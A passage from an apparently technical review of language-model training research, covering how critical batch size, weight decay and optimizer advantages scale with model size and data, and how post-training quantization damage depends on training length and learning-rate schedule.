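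Evidence from larger models is weaker. On ten public collections of training runs, grid-like subsets beat equally large fixed-ratio subsets only 50% of the time at the screen's standard setting. At 1 billion parameters and above, no subset of the fully trained collections was varied enough to pass the screen. Even in the main experiment, predicting loss better did not produce a credible division of compute. On Wikipedia text, one fixed-ratio fit implied an exponent of 0.36, while the matching grid fit implied 0.68 and estimated the irreducible loss as zero.

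## Batch size, weight decay and choice of optimizer

Kaplan and colleagues trained their models with batches of about half a million tokens, which was too large for the smallest models. The best batch size could depend on the size of the model (N), the amount of training text (D) or how far the loss has fallen. So could the best optimizer and the best *weight decay*, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Researchers have now varied N and D separately and found that the largest efficient batch depends mainly on D, the best weight decay depends mainly on D/N, and the advantage of newer optimizers shrinks as N grows but increases with D.

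### Critical batch size

Larger batches let developers split each step across more chips, so training finishes sooner. At first, doubling the batch size halves the number of steps needed to reach a given loss, so the total number of tokens stays the same. But each update is an average over the batch, and once that average is accurate, adding more text improves it little. Beyond that point, larger batches still reduce the number of steps, but the model needs more tokens, and so more compute, to reach the same loss.

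The *critical batch size* marks where this waste becomes significant. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, define it as the largest batch that reaches the target loss with no more than 20% extra tokens. The number of steps in their runs closely followed

$$K = K_{\min} + \frac{D_{\min}}{M}$$

where K is the number of steps, M is the batch size in tokens, K_min is the number of steps that even an unlimited batch would need, and D_min is the number of tokens that a very small batch would need. For their 1.2-billion-parameter model, K_min is about 3,900 steps and D_min about 22 billion tokens. With batches of 131,000 tokens, the formula gives 173,000 steps. A batch ten times as large, 1.3 million tokens, cuts that to 21,000 steps and uses 20% more text, so this is the critical batch size. Going on to 8.4 million tokens brings the run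 down to 6,500 steps, but it then needs 2.4 times as much text as it did with the smallest of these batches.

McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues proposed the same curve in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), but put the critical batch size at D_min/K_min, where a run uses twice the minimum number of tokens. By that definition, a run with a batch one-fifth of the critical size uses 20% more tokens than the minimum. Absolute figures from the two definitions are therefore not comparable, although their growth rates should be. Zhang and colleagues checked this by changing their 20% threshold to 10% or 50%, and the exponent for growth with data stayed between 0.44 and 0.48.

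In the 2018 explanation, the critical batch size depends on how noisy the gradient is. Early in training, most examples push the weights in similar directions, so a small batch gives a good estimate of the average gradient. Later, the shared direction becomes weaker relative to the variation between examples, and estimating it takes a larger batch. On this view, the critical batch size rises as the loss falls, and Kaplan and colleagues fitted it as a power law in the loss. Two models with the same loss would then have the same critical batch size, regardless of their size or how much text they had been trained on.

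### Growing the model, the data or both

Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on C4, a collection of web text, using batches of 33,000 to 8.4 million tokens. Counting the steps to a target loss is awkward with a decaying learning rate because the length of the run must be set in advance. They therefore kept the learning rate constant and evaluated a running average of the weights, which worked about as well as decay.

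When N and D grew together, at about 20 tokens per parameter, the critical batch size more than tripled.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Critical batch size (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 85M | 1.7B | 380,000 |
| 151M | 3.1B | 490,000 |
| 302M | 6.1B | 710,000 |
| 604M | 12.3B | 970,000 |
| 1.2B | 24.6B | 1,300,000 |

The fitted exponent in N was 0.47. But the larger models had also seen more text and reached a lower loss, so the trend could be due to model size, amount of text or loss.

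They then held D at 3.07 billion tokens and used the loss that each model had reached by that point as its target. The exponent in N fell to 0.087, which implies that the critical batch size grows about 1.3-fold from 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters, compared with 3.5-fold when the data grew too. This is also evidence against the loss-based view, because at equal D the larger models had reached a lower loss but their critical batch size hardly rose.

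In the remaining comparison, N stayed at 302 million while D ranged from 1.7 to 24.6 billion tokens, or 0.28 to 4 times the Chinchilla amount. The critical batch size grew as D to the power of 0.47, again about 3.5-fold over the range. The values of D matched those of the other four models in the table, so the team could compare each of them with a 302-million-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens. In each pair, the curves of steps against batch size largely overlapped.

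The three exponents are slightly inconsistent. If the critical batch size grew as N^0.087 × D^0.47, growing both together would give an exponent of 0.56, but the measured exponent was 0.47. This discrepancy is as large as the estimated effect of N, so these experiments cannot distinguish the effect of N from zero, though they leave little doubt that D matters far more.

How the parameters were arranged made no visible difference either. Quadrupling the number of layers in the 151-million-parameter model or doubling its width gives 604 million parameters, and the two larger models had nearly identical curves.

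There is a theoretical reason why the critical batch size would not depend on model size. If developers scale the initial weights and learning rate suitably, a network's loss curve at a given batch size approaches a limit as the network gets wider. Past some width, the curves for all batch sizes barely change, so the critical batch size barely changes either. For the effect of data, Zhang and colleagues proved that in linear regression, the largest batch that still learns at the best possible rate grows as a power of D when the main source of error is noise in the updates rather than the distance the weights still have to travel. Linear regression is very different from a transformer, so the proof makes the pattern plausible but does not predict its exponent.

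### Why loss seemed to explain it

In a larger study, *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the same exponent with a different method. They trained around 400 models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, at 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter, using a conventional schedule that lowers the learning rate to zero. For each model and batch size, they trained on several amounts of text, fitted a curve of loss against D, and used it to estimate how many tokens the model would need to reach a given loss.

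They found that critical batch size, as defined in 2018, grew as D^0.462. The two studies also differed in their text, sequence length, learning-rate schedule and use of weight decay, so their agreement is good evidence that the dependence on data is real. The fit, which came from the smaller runs, predicts a critical batch of about 4,250 sequences for the 3.3-billion-parameter model, and a rough estimate from two real runs was 4,610. The 111-million-parameter model fell below the trend at high data ratios, which is a small sign that critical batch size may not depend on D alone.

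Bergsma and colleagues also show why the earlier view could have looked correct. At a fixed data ratio, the size and data terms of the Chinchilla law nearly combine into one, so L − E is close to a power law in D. Any other quantity that follows a power law in D then also approximately follows one in L − E. When they plotted critical batch size against loss, points with the same data ratio lay roughly on a line, but each ratio had its own line, so no single curve fitted all the points.

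Distinguishing the two explanations requires models with the same loss but different amounts of training data, D. Under the fitted loss law, a 150-million-parameter model trained on 90 billion tokens and a 2.1-billion-parameter model trained on 4.2 billion tokens would both reach a loss of 2.6. Their critical batch sizes would be the same if loss determines them, but the smaller model's would be about four times as large under the law in D.

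Small models therefore need small batches only when they train on little text, as they do at the Chinchilla ratio. A batch of half a million tokens is above the 20% threshold for an 85-million-parameter model trained on 1.7 billion tokens, but would be well below it for the same model trained on 100 billion. This lets overtrained models use larger batches, an advantage in addition to needing little compute to run. In Bergsma and colleagues' large-batch runs, 266-million-parameter models trained on 80 tokens per parameter gave a better combination of loss, compute and training time than 610-million-parameter models trained on 20.

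### Batch size in a scaling law

Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, puts batch size directly into the loss law by splitting D into its two factors, batch size and steps:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{M^{\beta}} + \frac{G}{K^{\gamma}}$$

For a fixed D = MK, a larger batch shrinks the third term but enlarges the fourth, because it leaves fewer steps. Their sum is smallest when the batch size is proportional to $D^{\gamma/(\beta+\gamma)}$. Schaipp fitted the law to 246 results from a public collection of training runs and found that the best batch size grew as $D^{0.566}$. The learning-rate formula that Romanyukov and colleagues tested on tiny models came from the same collection. With Schaipp's fitted constants, the law also reproduces all three of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons.

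That is weaker support than it sounds, because the equation has no term in which N interacts with batch size, so the best batch size it gives is independent of N regardless of the data. A fairer test is to fit a separate law for each model size, which lets the best batch size vary with N, and check whether these laws predict better than the shared one. They predicted held-out runs slightly worse on this collection but better on a second one, possibly because the second collection's larger models used different optimizer settings. Schaipp also warns against using the law to divide compute between N and D. The fit to the first collection gives an irreducible loss of about zero, which cannot be right for natural text.

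The exponent for the *best* batch size, the one with the lowest loss for a given N and D, is less settled than the one for the critical size. Bergsma and colleagues found 0.383, well below Schaipp's 0.566. If the amount of text grows a hundredfold, the best batch grows about 6 times with Bergsma's exponent and about 14 times with Schaipp's. An earlier formula from DeepSeek makes the best batch size a function of compute. Bergsma and colleagues argue that this relationship has the same origin as the law in loss, since compute and D rise together when the data ratio is constant.

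### How the critical size changes during a run

These studies give one critical batch size for a whole run. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (*Critical Batch Size Revisited*, 2025) measured it at separate points in training, on the openly released OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They trained copies of a saved checkpoint for 2 billion more tokens, multiplying the batch size by a different factor for each copy and the learning rate by the square root of that factor. They defined the critical batch size as the largest one whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss at smaller batch sizes.

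The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and then leveled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. The two models followed similar paths, which extends the evidence that N has no effect to a model about six times larger than any in Zhang and colleagues' study. The *gradient noise scale*, which the 2018 theory offers as a shortcut for estimating the critical batch size, was too low by several orders of magnitude, and for the 7-billion-parameter model it did not follow the same path.

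The leveling-off is harder to reconcile with the other results. A rising curve implies that longer runs tolerate larger batches on average, but if the critical size stops rising, its average over a run approaches a ceiling and cannot keep growing as roughly the square root of D. Merrill and colleagues say it is unclear whether their curve fits that law. The measurements also differ slightly, since a batch that does little harm over 2 billion tokens might still do some over a full run, and Merrill and colleagues chose the 0.01 tolerance arbitrarily. The square-root law is well supported over the ranges that the two studies tested, but less certain for runs of trillions of tokens.

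The rising curve was useful in practice. A training run for a 1-billion-parameter model, on 608 billion tokens, started with batches of 1,024 documents and doubled the batch size twice. After a final stage of learning-rate decay, the model had a slightly lower loss than one that kept the small batch throughout (2.543 against 2.549), with 43% fewer steps.

### Weight decay and the data ratio

AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, makes two changes to a weight at every step. It removes a small fraction of the weight, equal to the learning rate η times the weight decay λ. It also adds an update calculated from recent text, scaled by the learning rate. Each update therefore fades as later steps shrink it, and the final weights amount to a running average of past updates. The average reaches back about 1/(ηλ) steps. Since a run has D/M steps, the share of the run that it covers is

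$$\tau = \frac{M}{\eta \lambda D}$$

This is the *AdamW timescale*. With a learning rate of 0.005 and a weight decay of 0.1, the average reaches back 2,000 steps, so τ is 0.2 in a run of 10,000 steps. The description is approximate because each update depends on the weights that earlier updates produced, but it leads to testable predictions.

Wang and Aitchison, who introduced this way of looking at AdamW in 2024, found on image tasks that the best timescale stayed the same as models and datasets grew. Bergsma and colleagues tested the idea on language models. Part of it held up. At 610 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, the best τ was stable while the batch size varied 32-fold, which means that weight decay should rise in proportion to the batch. But it did not stay constant as the data ratio changed. Across all their models the best value followed

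$$\tau_{\text{best}} = 1.084 \times \left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{-0.527}$$

At 20 tokens per parameter the best average covers about 22% of the run, at 200 about 7%, and at 1,000 about 3%.

They had trained several model sizes at each of the main ratios, so they could distinguish a dependence on D/N from one on D. The law also held for four larger configurations left out of the fit. One of these, a 3.3-billion-parameter model at 30 tokens per parameter, took about a thousand times the compute of a 111-million-parameter model at 20, yet the two belong close together on the curve, which would be hard to explain by a trend in size or compute.

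As D grows, the average covers a smaller share of the training data but more tokens in total. Multiplying the formula by D gives its length in tokens, roughly N^0.53 × D^0.47, which is close to the geometric mean of N and D. For a 100-million-parameter model, that is about 450 million tokens in a 2-billion-token run and 2.8 billion in a 100-billion-token run. If the learning rate and batch size stay the same, the longer run needs about one-sixth of the weight decay. Many published recipes use a weight decay of 0.1 regardless of run length.

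A poorly tuned weight decay usually raises the loss only slightly. For a 111-million-parameter model trained on 200 tokens per parameter, tuning it lowered the loss from 2.810 to 2.805, while repeated runs with different random starts varied by up to 0.003. Tuning helped more with very large batches, lowering the loss from 2.923 to 2.891 for a 610-million-parameter model with 8,064 sequences per batch. A difference of a few hundredths can still decide a comparison between two optimizers.

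### Do newer optimizers keep their advantage?

Many recent papers propose replacements for AdamW, and they often report that the new method reaches the same loss with half the tokens. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of these replacements against AdamW on models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. Training used 20 to 160 tokens per non-embedding parameter, or 1 to 8 times the Chinchilla ratio.

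Their main precaution was to tune every optimizer separately. They varied one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and cycled through the settings until nothing improved. They did this in full for six combinations of model size and data. For six more, they retuned only the settings whose best values had changed. They measured speedup as the number of tokens AdamW would need to match the new optimizer's loss, divided by the number the new optimizer used.

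No optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The fastest were matrix-based methods, which treat a layer's weight matrix as a whole, whereas AdamW scales each weight's update individually. Muon evens out the strength of an update across directions in the matrix. SOAP rotates the matrix into coordinates derived from past gradients and runs an Adam-style update there.

The speedups of the leading matrix methods grew with the data budget at a fixed model size, but shrank as models got larger. At 8 times the Chinchilla ratio, they fell from as much as 1.4 at 130 million parameters to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion. Because that comparison keeps the ratio constant, the largest model also had about nine times as much text as the smallest. More text raises the speedup, so the decline should be steeper when the amount of text is held constant.

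The ranking of optimizers also changed with the data ratio. Muon led at 1 to 4 times the Chinchilla ratio, but SOAP and a related method called Kron overtook it at 8 times. At 16 times, SOAP beat Muon at both model sizes tested, 130 million and 300 million parameters. Wen and colleagues conjecture that SOAP and Kron benefit in long runs from tracking how large past gradients were in different directions, which Muon does not do.

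At 1.2 billion parameters, matrix methods such as Muon kept little of their advantage over AdamW. Average accuracy on ten benchmarks was 67.0% for Muon and 67.2% for AdamW. Matrix methods also need extra computation at each step. A good implementation can keep this overhead below 10%, but an overhead near that limit would cancel a 1.1-fold saving in tokens.

### How earlier tests overstated the gains

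Much of the claimed twofold speedup over AdamW came from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW baseline. Several papers took their baseline from the GPT-3 recipe, which uses a peak learning rate of 0.0006 for a model of about 100 million parameters. Wen and colleagues found that raising the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. The original SOAP paper tuned its baseline separately, and its claim of a 1.4-fold speedup was among the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

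Giving both optimizers the same settings does not make a test fair either. The best weight decay was around 0.1 for AdamW, 0.5 for Kron and 0.6 for Lion. Bergsma and colleagues found that the best value for AdamW also changes with the data ratio and batch size. A fixed weight decay can therefore suit the AdamW baseline at one ratio and handicap it at another, which would look like a change in the new optimizer's benefit.

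Even a well-tuned comparison at a single ratio would have missed the pattern. Muon wins at the Chinchilla ratio, and the results there give no sign that SOAP would overtake it with more text. Wen and colleagues point out that an earlier scaling study of Muon covered only that ratio, and that the SOAP paper tested models only up to about 600 million parameters. Comparing unfinished runs can also mislead, because the loss curves of different optimizers can cross several times while the learning rate decays, and a method that is ahead halfway through may finish behind.

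Batch size also affects the ranking. A benchmark published at about the same time by Semenov and colleagues (2025) ranked Mars and AdEMAMix, which smooth out noise in the updates, ahead of Muon. According to Wen and colleagues, the likely reason is that the benchmark's most carefully tuned experiments used batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, whereas their own used at least 400,000. Smaller batches give noisier updates, so methods that reduce noise help more. Xu (2026), in *Survey of Optimizers*, reviews the literature up to August 2026 and finds no optimizer that beats AdamW in every setting. Xu also describes a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with AdEMAMix on 101 billion tokens that matched one trained with AdamW on 197 billion, which does not fit a general decline in the advantage over AdamW as models grow. Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix, so its advantage has not been measured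 against their tuned baseline.

### Is the decline really an effect of size?

The drop to 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters has at least two other possible explanations. One is imperfect tuning. Wen and colleagues tuned models separately only up to 520 million parameters and extrapolated the settings for the largest ones. They checked the extrapolation for AdamW with a full search at the Chinchilla ratio, and the extrapolated settings came within 0.003 of the best loss. By the refitted Chinchilla law, a difference of 0.003 at this model's largest budget, 193 billion tokens, is equivalent to about 5% of the training text, or half of the remaining speedup. They made no such check for Muon. If Muon's extrapolated settings were slightly further from optimal than AdamW's, part of the decline would be a tuning error. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026)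 cites work by Qiu and colleagues (2025) in which the gains of matrix-based optimizers disappeared when the settings were scaled incorrectly.

Model shape is also a confound, because Wen and colleagues gave all four models 32 layers and increased only the width, from 512 to 1,536. The ratio of width to depth rose from 16 to 48, passing the value of about 37 that *Neural Scaling Universality* estimated to be best. The matrix-based methods may have helped the smallest models partly because those models were narrow for their depth.

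Extrapolating further is riskier. Their scaling law, fitted to 16 runs, predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and the Chinchilla ratio. But developers typically train models of that size on about 50 times as much text, and in these experiments more text favored the matrix methods, though SOAP more than Muon. At least one large model, Kimi K2, has used a variant of Muon. It is still unknown whether, at realistic ratios, greater model size reduces the matrix methods' advantage more than extra text increases it.

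### One law for several optimizers

A scaling law that covered several optimizers could help answer this, and Volkova and colleagues tried to build one. They trained over 250 models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters, at 30 to 200 tokens per parameter, using AdamW, Muon, SOAP and two other matrix-based methods. Fitting the Chinchilla law separately to each optimizer gave constants too unstable to compare. For SOAP, the size coefficient A was 2,175 with a standard deviation of 4,723, although the predicted losses were accurate.

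Their solution is to fit the five constants once, on AdamW, and give every other optimizer just two numbers of its own:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{(\rho_N N)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(\rho_D D)^{\beta}}$$

If ρ_D is 1.3, each token counts as much as 1.3 tokens would with AdamW, and if ρ_N is 1.3, the model behaves as though it had 30% more parameters. Having fewer constants to fit makes the estimates more stable, and Volkova and colleagues report much smaller extrapolation errors.

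An optimizer that raises only ρ_D saves the same proportion of tokens at every model size and data budget. One with ρ_N above 1 lowers the size term by an amount that does not depend on D. Its speedup grows with D, because the data term flattens out and AdamW needs more and more text to match that reduction. The speedup falls as N grows, because the size term itself shrinks. Wen and colleagues found this pattern. At a constant data ratio, the two effects nearly cancel unless α is clearly larger than β. In the AdamW fit, α is 0.49 and β is 0.38, so the speedup could decline somewhat with scale.

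To divide a compute budget, however, Volkova and colleagues simplify the law and treat the choice of optimizer as a change in ρ_D alone. This version implies a constant speedup, which contradicts Wen and colleagues' measurements. The two studies also tuned differently. Volkova and colleagues chose most settings on their 50-million-parameter model and retuned only the learning rate at larger sizes, while Wen and colleagues searched more settings but had to extrapolate all of them for their largest models.

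## Accuracy lost when weights are stored in fewer bits

Developers usually train a language model with 16 or 32 bits per weight, then round the weights to 8, 4 or even 3 bits before deploying it, a step known as *post-training quantization*. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model from 140 gigabytes to 35. Text generation also tends to get faster, because the main bottleneck is fetching weights from memory. The model loses some accuracy, and the loss ranges from negligible to large enough to make the model useless. Researchers first attributed this variation to parameter count, then to training tokens per parameter, and most recently to the learning-rate schedule.

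### How one large number spoils the rest

The simplest method scales a group of numbers so that the largest just fits the available range, then rounds each one to the nearest whole number. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, write the 8-bit version as

$$x_{\text{int}} = \text{round}\left(\frac{127\,x}{\max|x|}\right)$$

Undoing the scaling afterwards gives an approximation of the original number. With 4 bits the 127 becomes 7, and with 3 bits it becomes 3. Four invented numbers come back as follows:

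| Original | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 8 bits, with a 60 in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.945 |
| 0.62 | 0.622 | 0.571 | 0.667 | 0.472 |
| −0.27 | −0.268 | −0.286 | −0.333 | −0.472 |
| 0.11 | 0.110 | 0.143 | 0 | 0 |

At 8 bits the representable values are 0.008 apart, and the numbers barely change. At 3 bits they are a third apart, and the smallest number rounds to zero. In the last column, adding a fifth value, 60, to the group does more harm than removing five of the eight bits. It widens the 8-bit steps to 0.47, so the smallest number again rounds to zero, and 0.62 and −0.27 end up with the same magnitude.

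Such extreme values cause problems mainly in the activations, the numbers passed between layers while the model runs. Rounding only the weights largely avoids these problems, but rounding the activations too lets the chip multiply in fast 8-bit arithmetic. The studies from 2022 and 2023 rounded both to 8 bits. Later studies mostly rounded only the weights, to between 2 and 4 bits, using GPTQ, a method that rounds a layer's weights in stages and adjusts the remaining ones to offset the error so far. The three explanations therefore do not all concern the same kind of accuracy loss.

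### A threshold near 6.7 billion parameters

Dettmers and colleagues applied 8-bit rounding to five Meta models and measured their perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. Their figures translate into these increases in loss, in nats:

| Method | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scale per matrix | 1.23 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| A scale for each row and column | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
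| The same, with outliers kept at 16 bits | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With either of the first two methods, the rounded 13-billion-parameter model performed worse than the rounded 6.7-billion-parameter one. Dettmers and colleagues traced the damage to *outlier features*, which are positions in the hidden-state vector whose values reach a magnitude of at least 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and for at least 6% of the tokens. In a 6.7-billion-parameter model, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 such values, all in six positions.

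Setting these few positions to zero raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000%, whereas zeroing seven random positions raised it by 0.1%. The method in the last row of the table therefore uses 16-bit arithmetic for the outlier positions, about 0.1% of the values, and 8-bit for everything else.

The outliers appeared to spread suddenly when plotted against parameter count. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers affected rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of token positions from 35% to 75%. The same data showed a smooth rise when plotted against perplexity. The number of outlier features also increased steadily as perplexity fell, but not as size grew. Dettmers and colleagues concluded that size was only one of several factors in the outliers' spread, along with the amount and quality of training data.

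Their own results give further reasons to doubt a threshold in size. The simplest method damaged the 125-million-parameter model most, so the damage did not rise steadily with parameter count. The outlier analysis covered ten models from three developers. The 6-billion-parameter model was GPT-J, from the research group EleutherAI, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model came from Meta, so the jump in outliers between them coincides with a change of training text and software.

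### Different settings at the same size

Meta's OPT-175B lost much of its accuracy under simple 8-bit rounding, but BLOOM-176B, a model of nearly the same size, lost little. In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) looked for the reason by training 6-billion-parameter models from scratch. The models shared an architecture and batch size and differed only in optimizer settings, dropout and number format. The team compared them after 75,000 steps, or at most about 39 billion tokens, so N and D were the same for every model.

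They then rounded weights and activations to 8 bits and averaged the relative drop in accuracy over eight tasks. The drop was 0.09% with a weight decay of 0.1 and 1.36% with 0.001. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of individual updates, reduced the drop. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, increased it. So did the float16 number format, which covers a narrower range of magnitudes than bfloat16. With float16 and a weight decay of 0.01, the drop was 1.73%. Before rounding, the models were about equally accurate, except for those trained with the heaviest dropout. The float16 result also fits the two large models, since BLOOM's developers trained in bfloat16 and OPT's in float16.

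Even the worst of these settings reduced accuracy far less than rounding did in OPT-66B, which lost about 42% on three of the tasks, so the 6-billion-parameter experiments reproduced only a mild version of the problem. A 52-billion-parameter model that Ahmadian and colleagues trained with the most favorable settings is better evidence against a size threshold. It lost about 0.26% of its accuracy after 8-bit rounding. (The paper also gives this result as a loss of 0.24% and as a gain of 0.08%, all negligible.) Rounding its weights alone to 4 bits reduced its accuracy by 3.6%.

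Model size could still affect how much bad settings matter. Ahmadian and colleagues had started with 410-million-parameter models and found so little damage that they moved up to 6 billion parameters. But small models can also develop outliers. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (2024), He, Noci and colleagues found them at about 130 million parameters, where their measure of how unequal the activations are rose more than 10,000-fold during training. When they trained a model with the OPT-125M design, using its usual architecture and Adam, 8-bit rounding raised its perplexity from 16.0 to 63.4.

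He and colleagues then changed both the architecture and the optimizer. They removed the normalization layers, which rescale each hidden vector to a standard size, and stabilized training in other ways. They also replaced Adam with SOAP, because Adam scales each weight's update separately, which tends to promote outliers. With both changes, rounding raised perplexity only from 14.71 to 14.87. The new architecture learned as well as the old one at 1.2 billion parameters, and the team tested their methods at up to 7 billion. A transformer can therefore perform well without outlier features, although one that has already developed them depends on them.

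Early signs also suggested that training duration mattered. In Ahmadian and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter runs, the damage from rounding grew with the number of training steps. *S2D* (Chavan, Lele and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trend in image models, where outliers become more severe from CLIP to SigLIP to SigLIP2, each trained more extensively than the last. The paper attributes this to prolonged training with AdamW. But the three models also differ in their data and training methods, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of duration.

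### More text, more damage

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, varied N and D separately. They trained models with 30 to 220 million non-embedding parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, which takes the data ratio up to almost 900, and rounded the weights with GPTQ. The added loss δ followed

$$\delta = C_T \, \frac{D^{\gamma_D}}{N^{\gamma_N}} \, e^{-P/\gamma}$$

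where P is the number of bits per weight. The fitted exponents were 0.51 for D and 0.34 for N, and γ was 0.59. Doubling the training text thus multiplies the damage by 1.42, doubling the parameters divides it by 1.27, and removing one bit multiplies it by about 5.4.

Training a model for longer can make it worse once its weights are rounded. More text lowers the loss before rounding, but by less and less, while the damage from rounding keeps growing roughly as the square root of D. Beyond some amount of text, the damage grows faster than the loss falls. Kumar and colleagues observed this in heavily overtrained models at low precision. By their fitted constants, each extra bit multiplies the amount of text needed to reach that point by about 5.4, so at 8 bits the amount is unrealistically large. They suggested that a model stores more information in its weights as training goes on, so any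 disturbance to the weights destroys more. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) notes that overtrained models are also harder to fine-tune.

At about the same time, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, fitted a similar law to rounded checkpoints of six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters:

$$\delta = 0.017 \times \frac{D^{0.525}}{N^{0.226} \, P^{5.50}}$$

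The law gives nearly the same dependence on D, and going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies the damage by 4.9. From laws of this form they predicted how much training text it would take for 4-bit rounding to do a given amount of damage:

| Parameters | Tokens for 0.2 nats of damage | Tokens for 0.5 nats of damage |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4.5T | 18T |
| 70B | 17T | 70T |
| 405B | 48T | 196T |

Raising the loss by 0.5 nats lowers the probability of the correct token to about 60% of its previous value, on geometric average. For models trained on 100 trillion tokens, the formula predicts that storing weights in 4 bits raises the loss by 1.1 nats at 7 billion parameters and 0.4 nats at 405 billion. Ouyang and colleagues forecast severe damage at 2 and 3 bits. These forecasts extrapolate far beyond the data used for the fit, which came from checkpoints trained on at most 206 billion tokens, almost 500 times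 fewer.

Kumar and colleagues describe their formula as approximately a law in tokens per parameter because the exponents of D and N are similar. The exponents are not equal, however, and the difference matters over a wide range of sizes. If N and D both grow a hundredfold, the ratio stays the same, but the damage doubles under Kumar and colleagues' constants and quadruples under Ouyang and colleagues'. In a suite with a constant data ratio, rounding would therefore damage larger models more. A researcher could easily attribute this to their parameter count, although in both formulas adding parameters alone reduces the damage.

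### What else changes in a longer run

The Pythia checkpoints came from partway through single runs, in which the learning rate falls as tokens accumulate. Later checkpoints have both seen more text and trained at a lower learning rate, so comparing them with earlier ones cannot separate the two effects. The same problem affects Ouyang and colleagues' explanation, which is that rounding pushes late weights outside the narrow range in which they have recently moved. They based this on the observation that weights change a lot between early checkpoints and very little between late ones, but a falling learning rate would also make the changes smaller.

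Kumar and colleagues avoided part of this problem by training a separate model for each amount of text, with a cosine schedule in every run, but a longer cosine run still spends more steps at low learning rates. They repeated the experiment at 30 million parameters with a linear schedule and again found that damage grew with the amount of text. A linear schedule also lowers the learning rate throughout the run, so this check could not show whether the decay caused the increase.

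### Damage during learning-rate decay

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, examined hundreds of checkpoints from six open model families, with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. They measured damage as the percentage increase in loss after rounding the weights to 3 or 4 bits. The most useful runs had a *warmup-stable-decay* schedule, which holds the learning rate constant for most of training and lowers it only at the end, so D can grow while the learning rate stays fixed.

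SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, trained at a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens. The damage from storing its weights in 4 bits rose early on and then stayed roughly flat, whereas Kumar and colleagues' formula predicts that it should have more than tripled between 1 and 10 trillion tokens. When the learning rate decayed, the damage rose sharply, to a higher level than at any earlier point. In the OLMo2 models, which had a different schedule, the damage also rose as the learning rate fell, gradually during a slow cosine decay and then sharply during a short, steep decay at the end.

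However, a model in the constant stage is unfinished, and developers release finished ones. To compare finished models, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model on up to 100 billion tokens, copied it at 12, 28, 46, 64 and 82 billion tokens, and cooled each copy down by lowering its learning rate. Storing the weights in 4 bits did similar damage to all the cooled-down models, even though the amount of training text had grown about eightfold. According to the 2024 formula, that growth should have nearly tripled the damage.

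They also reran part of Kumar and colleagues' experiment on models with 70 and 160 million parameters. Under the original cosine schedule, the damage from storing weights in fewer bits clearly grew with the amount of training text, as in the original experiment. Under a warmup–stable–decay schedule that could reach a lower loss, the damage grew more slowly at 70 million parameters and did not grow at 160 million. Changing the schedule therefore removed most of the effect, although it had explained little of the disagreement between the Kaplan and Chinchilla studies.

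SmolLM3's later training is further evidence that damage from quantization does not simply grow with the number of training tokens. Training on longer documents reduced the damage, a reasoning stage increased it considerably, and later fine-tuning stages reduced it again. Ouyang and colleagues had warned that their law covered only models trained in a single stage.

### Why a lower learning rate might matter

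In Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' 160-million-parameter runs, rounding did less damage to models trained at higher peak learning rates. Peak rates of 0.001 and 0.003 gave similar losses before rounding, but the model trained at 0.003 degraded less when rounded. Loss before rounding therefore cannot explain all the differences in damage, although Dettmers and colleagues' plots against perplexity might have suggested that it does. Higher weight decay also reduced the damage, as in the 6-billion-parameter experiments of 2023, but by less than a higher learning rate did.

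Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues propose that rounding does more damage when the loss curves steeply around the trained weights, because a small change to the weights then raises the loss a lot. Their estimate of total curvature stayed stable at a constant learning rate and rose abruptly during decay, much as the damage did. Rounding moved the weights farther in models trained at higher learning rates, but those models lost less accuracy because the loss around their weights was flatter. Kumar and colleagues had speculated in 2024 that curvature makes overtrained models fragile, but they linked it to the amount of training.

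This remains a hypothesis, because curvature and damage can rise together without one causing the other. The learning rate at the end of training does not fully explain the damage either. In one comparison, a cosine schedule with a much higher peak produced less damage and a lower loss than a warmup–stable–decay schedule, even though the cosine schedule's learning rate had fallen further by the end.

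### What is left of the data effect

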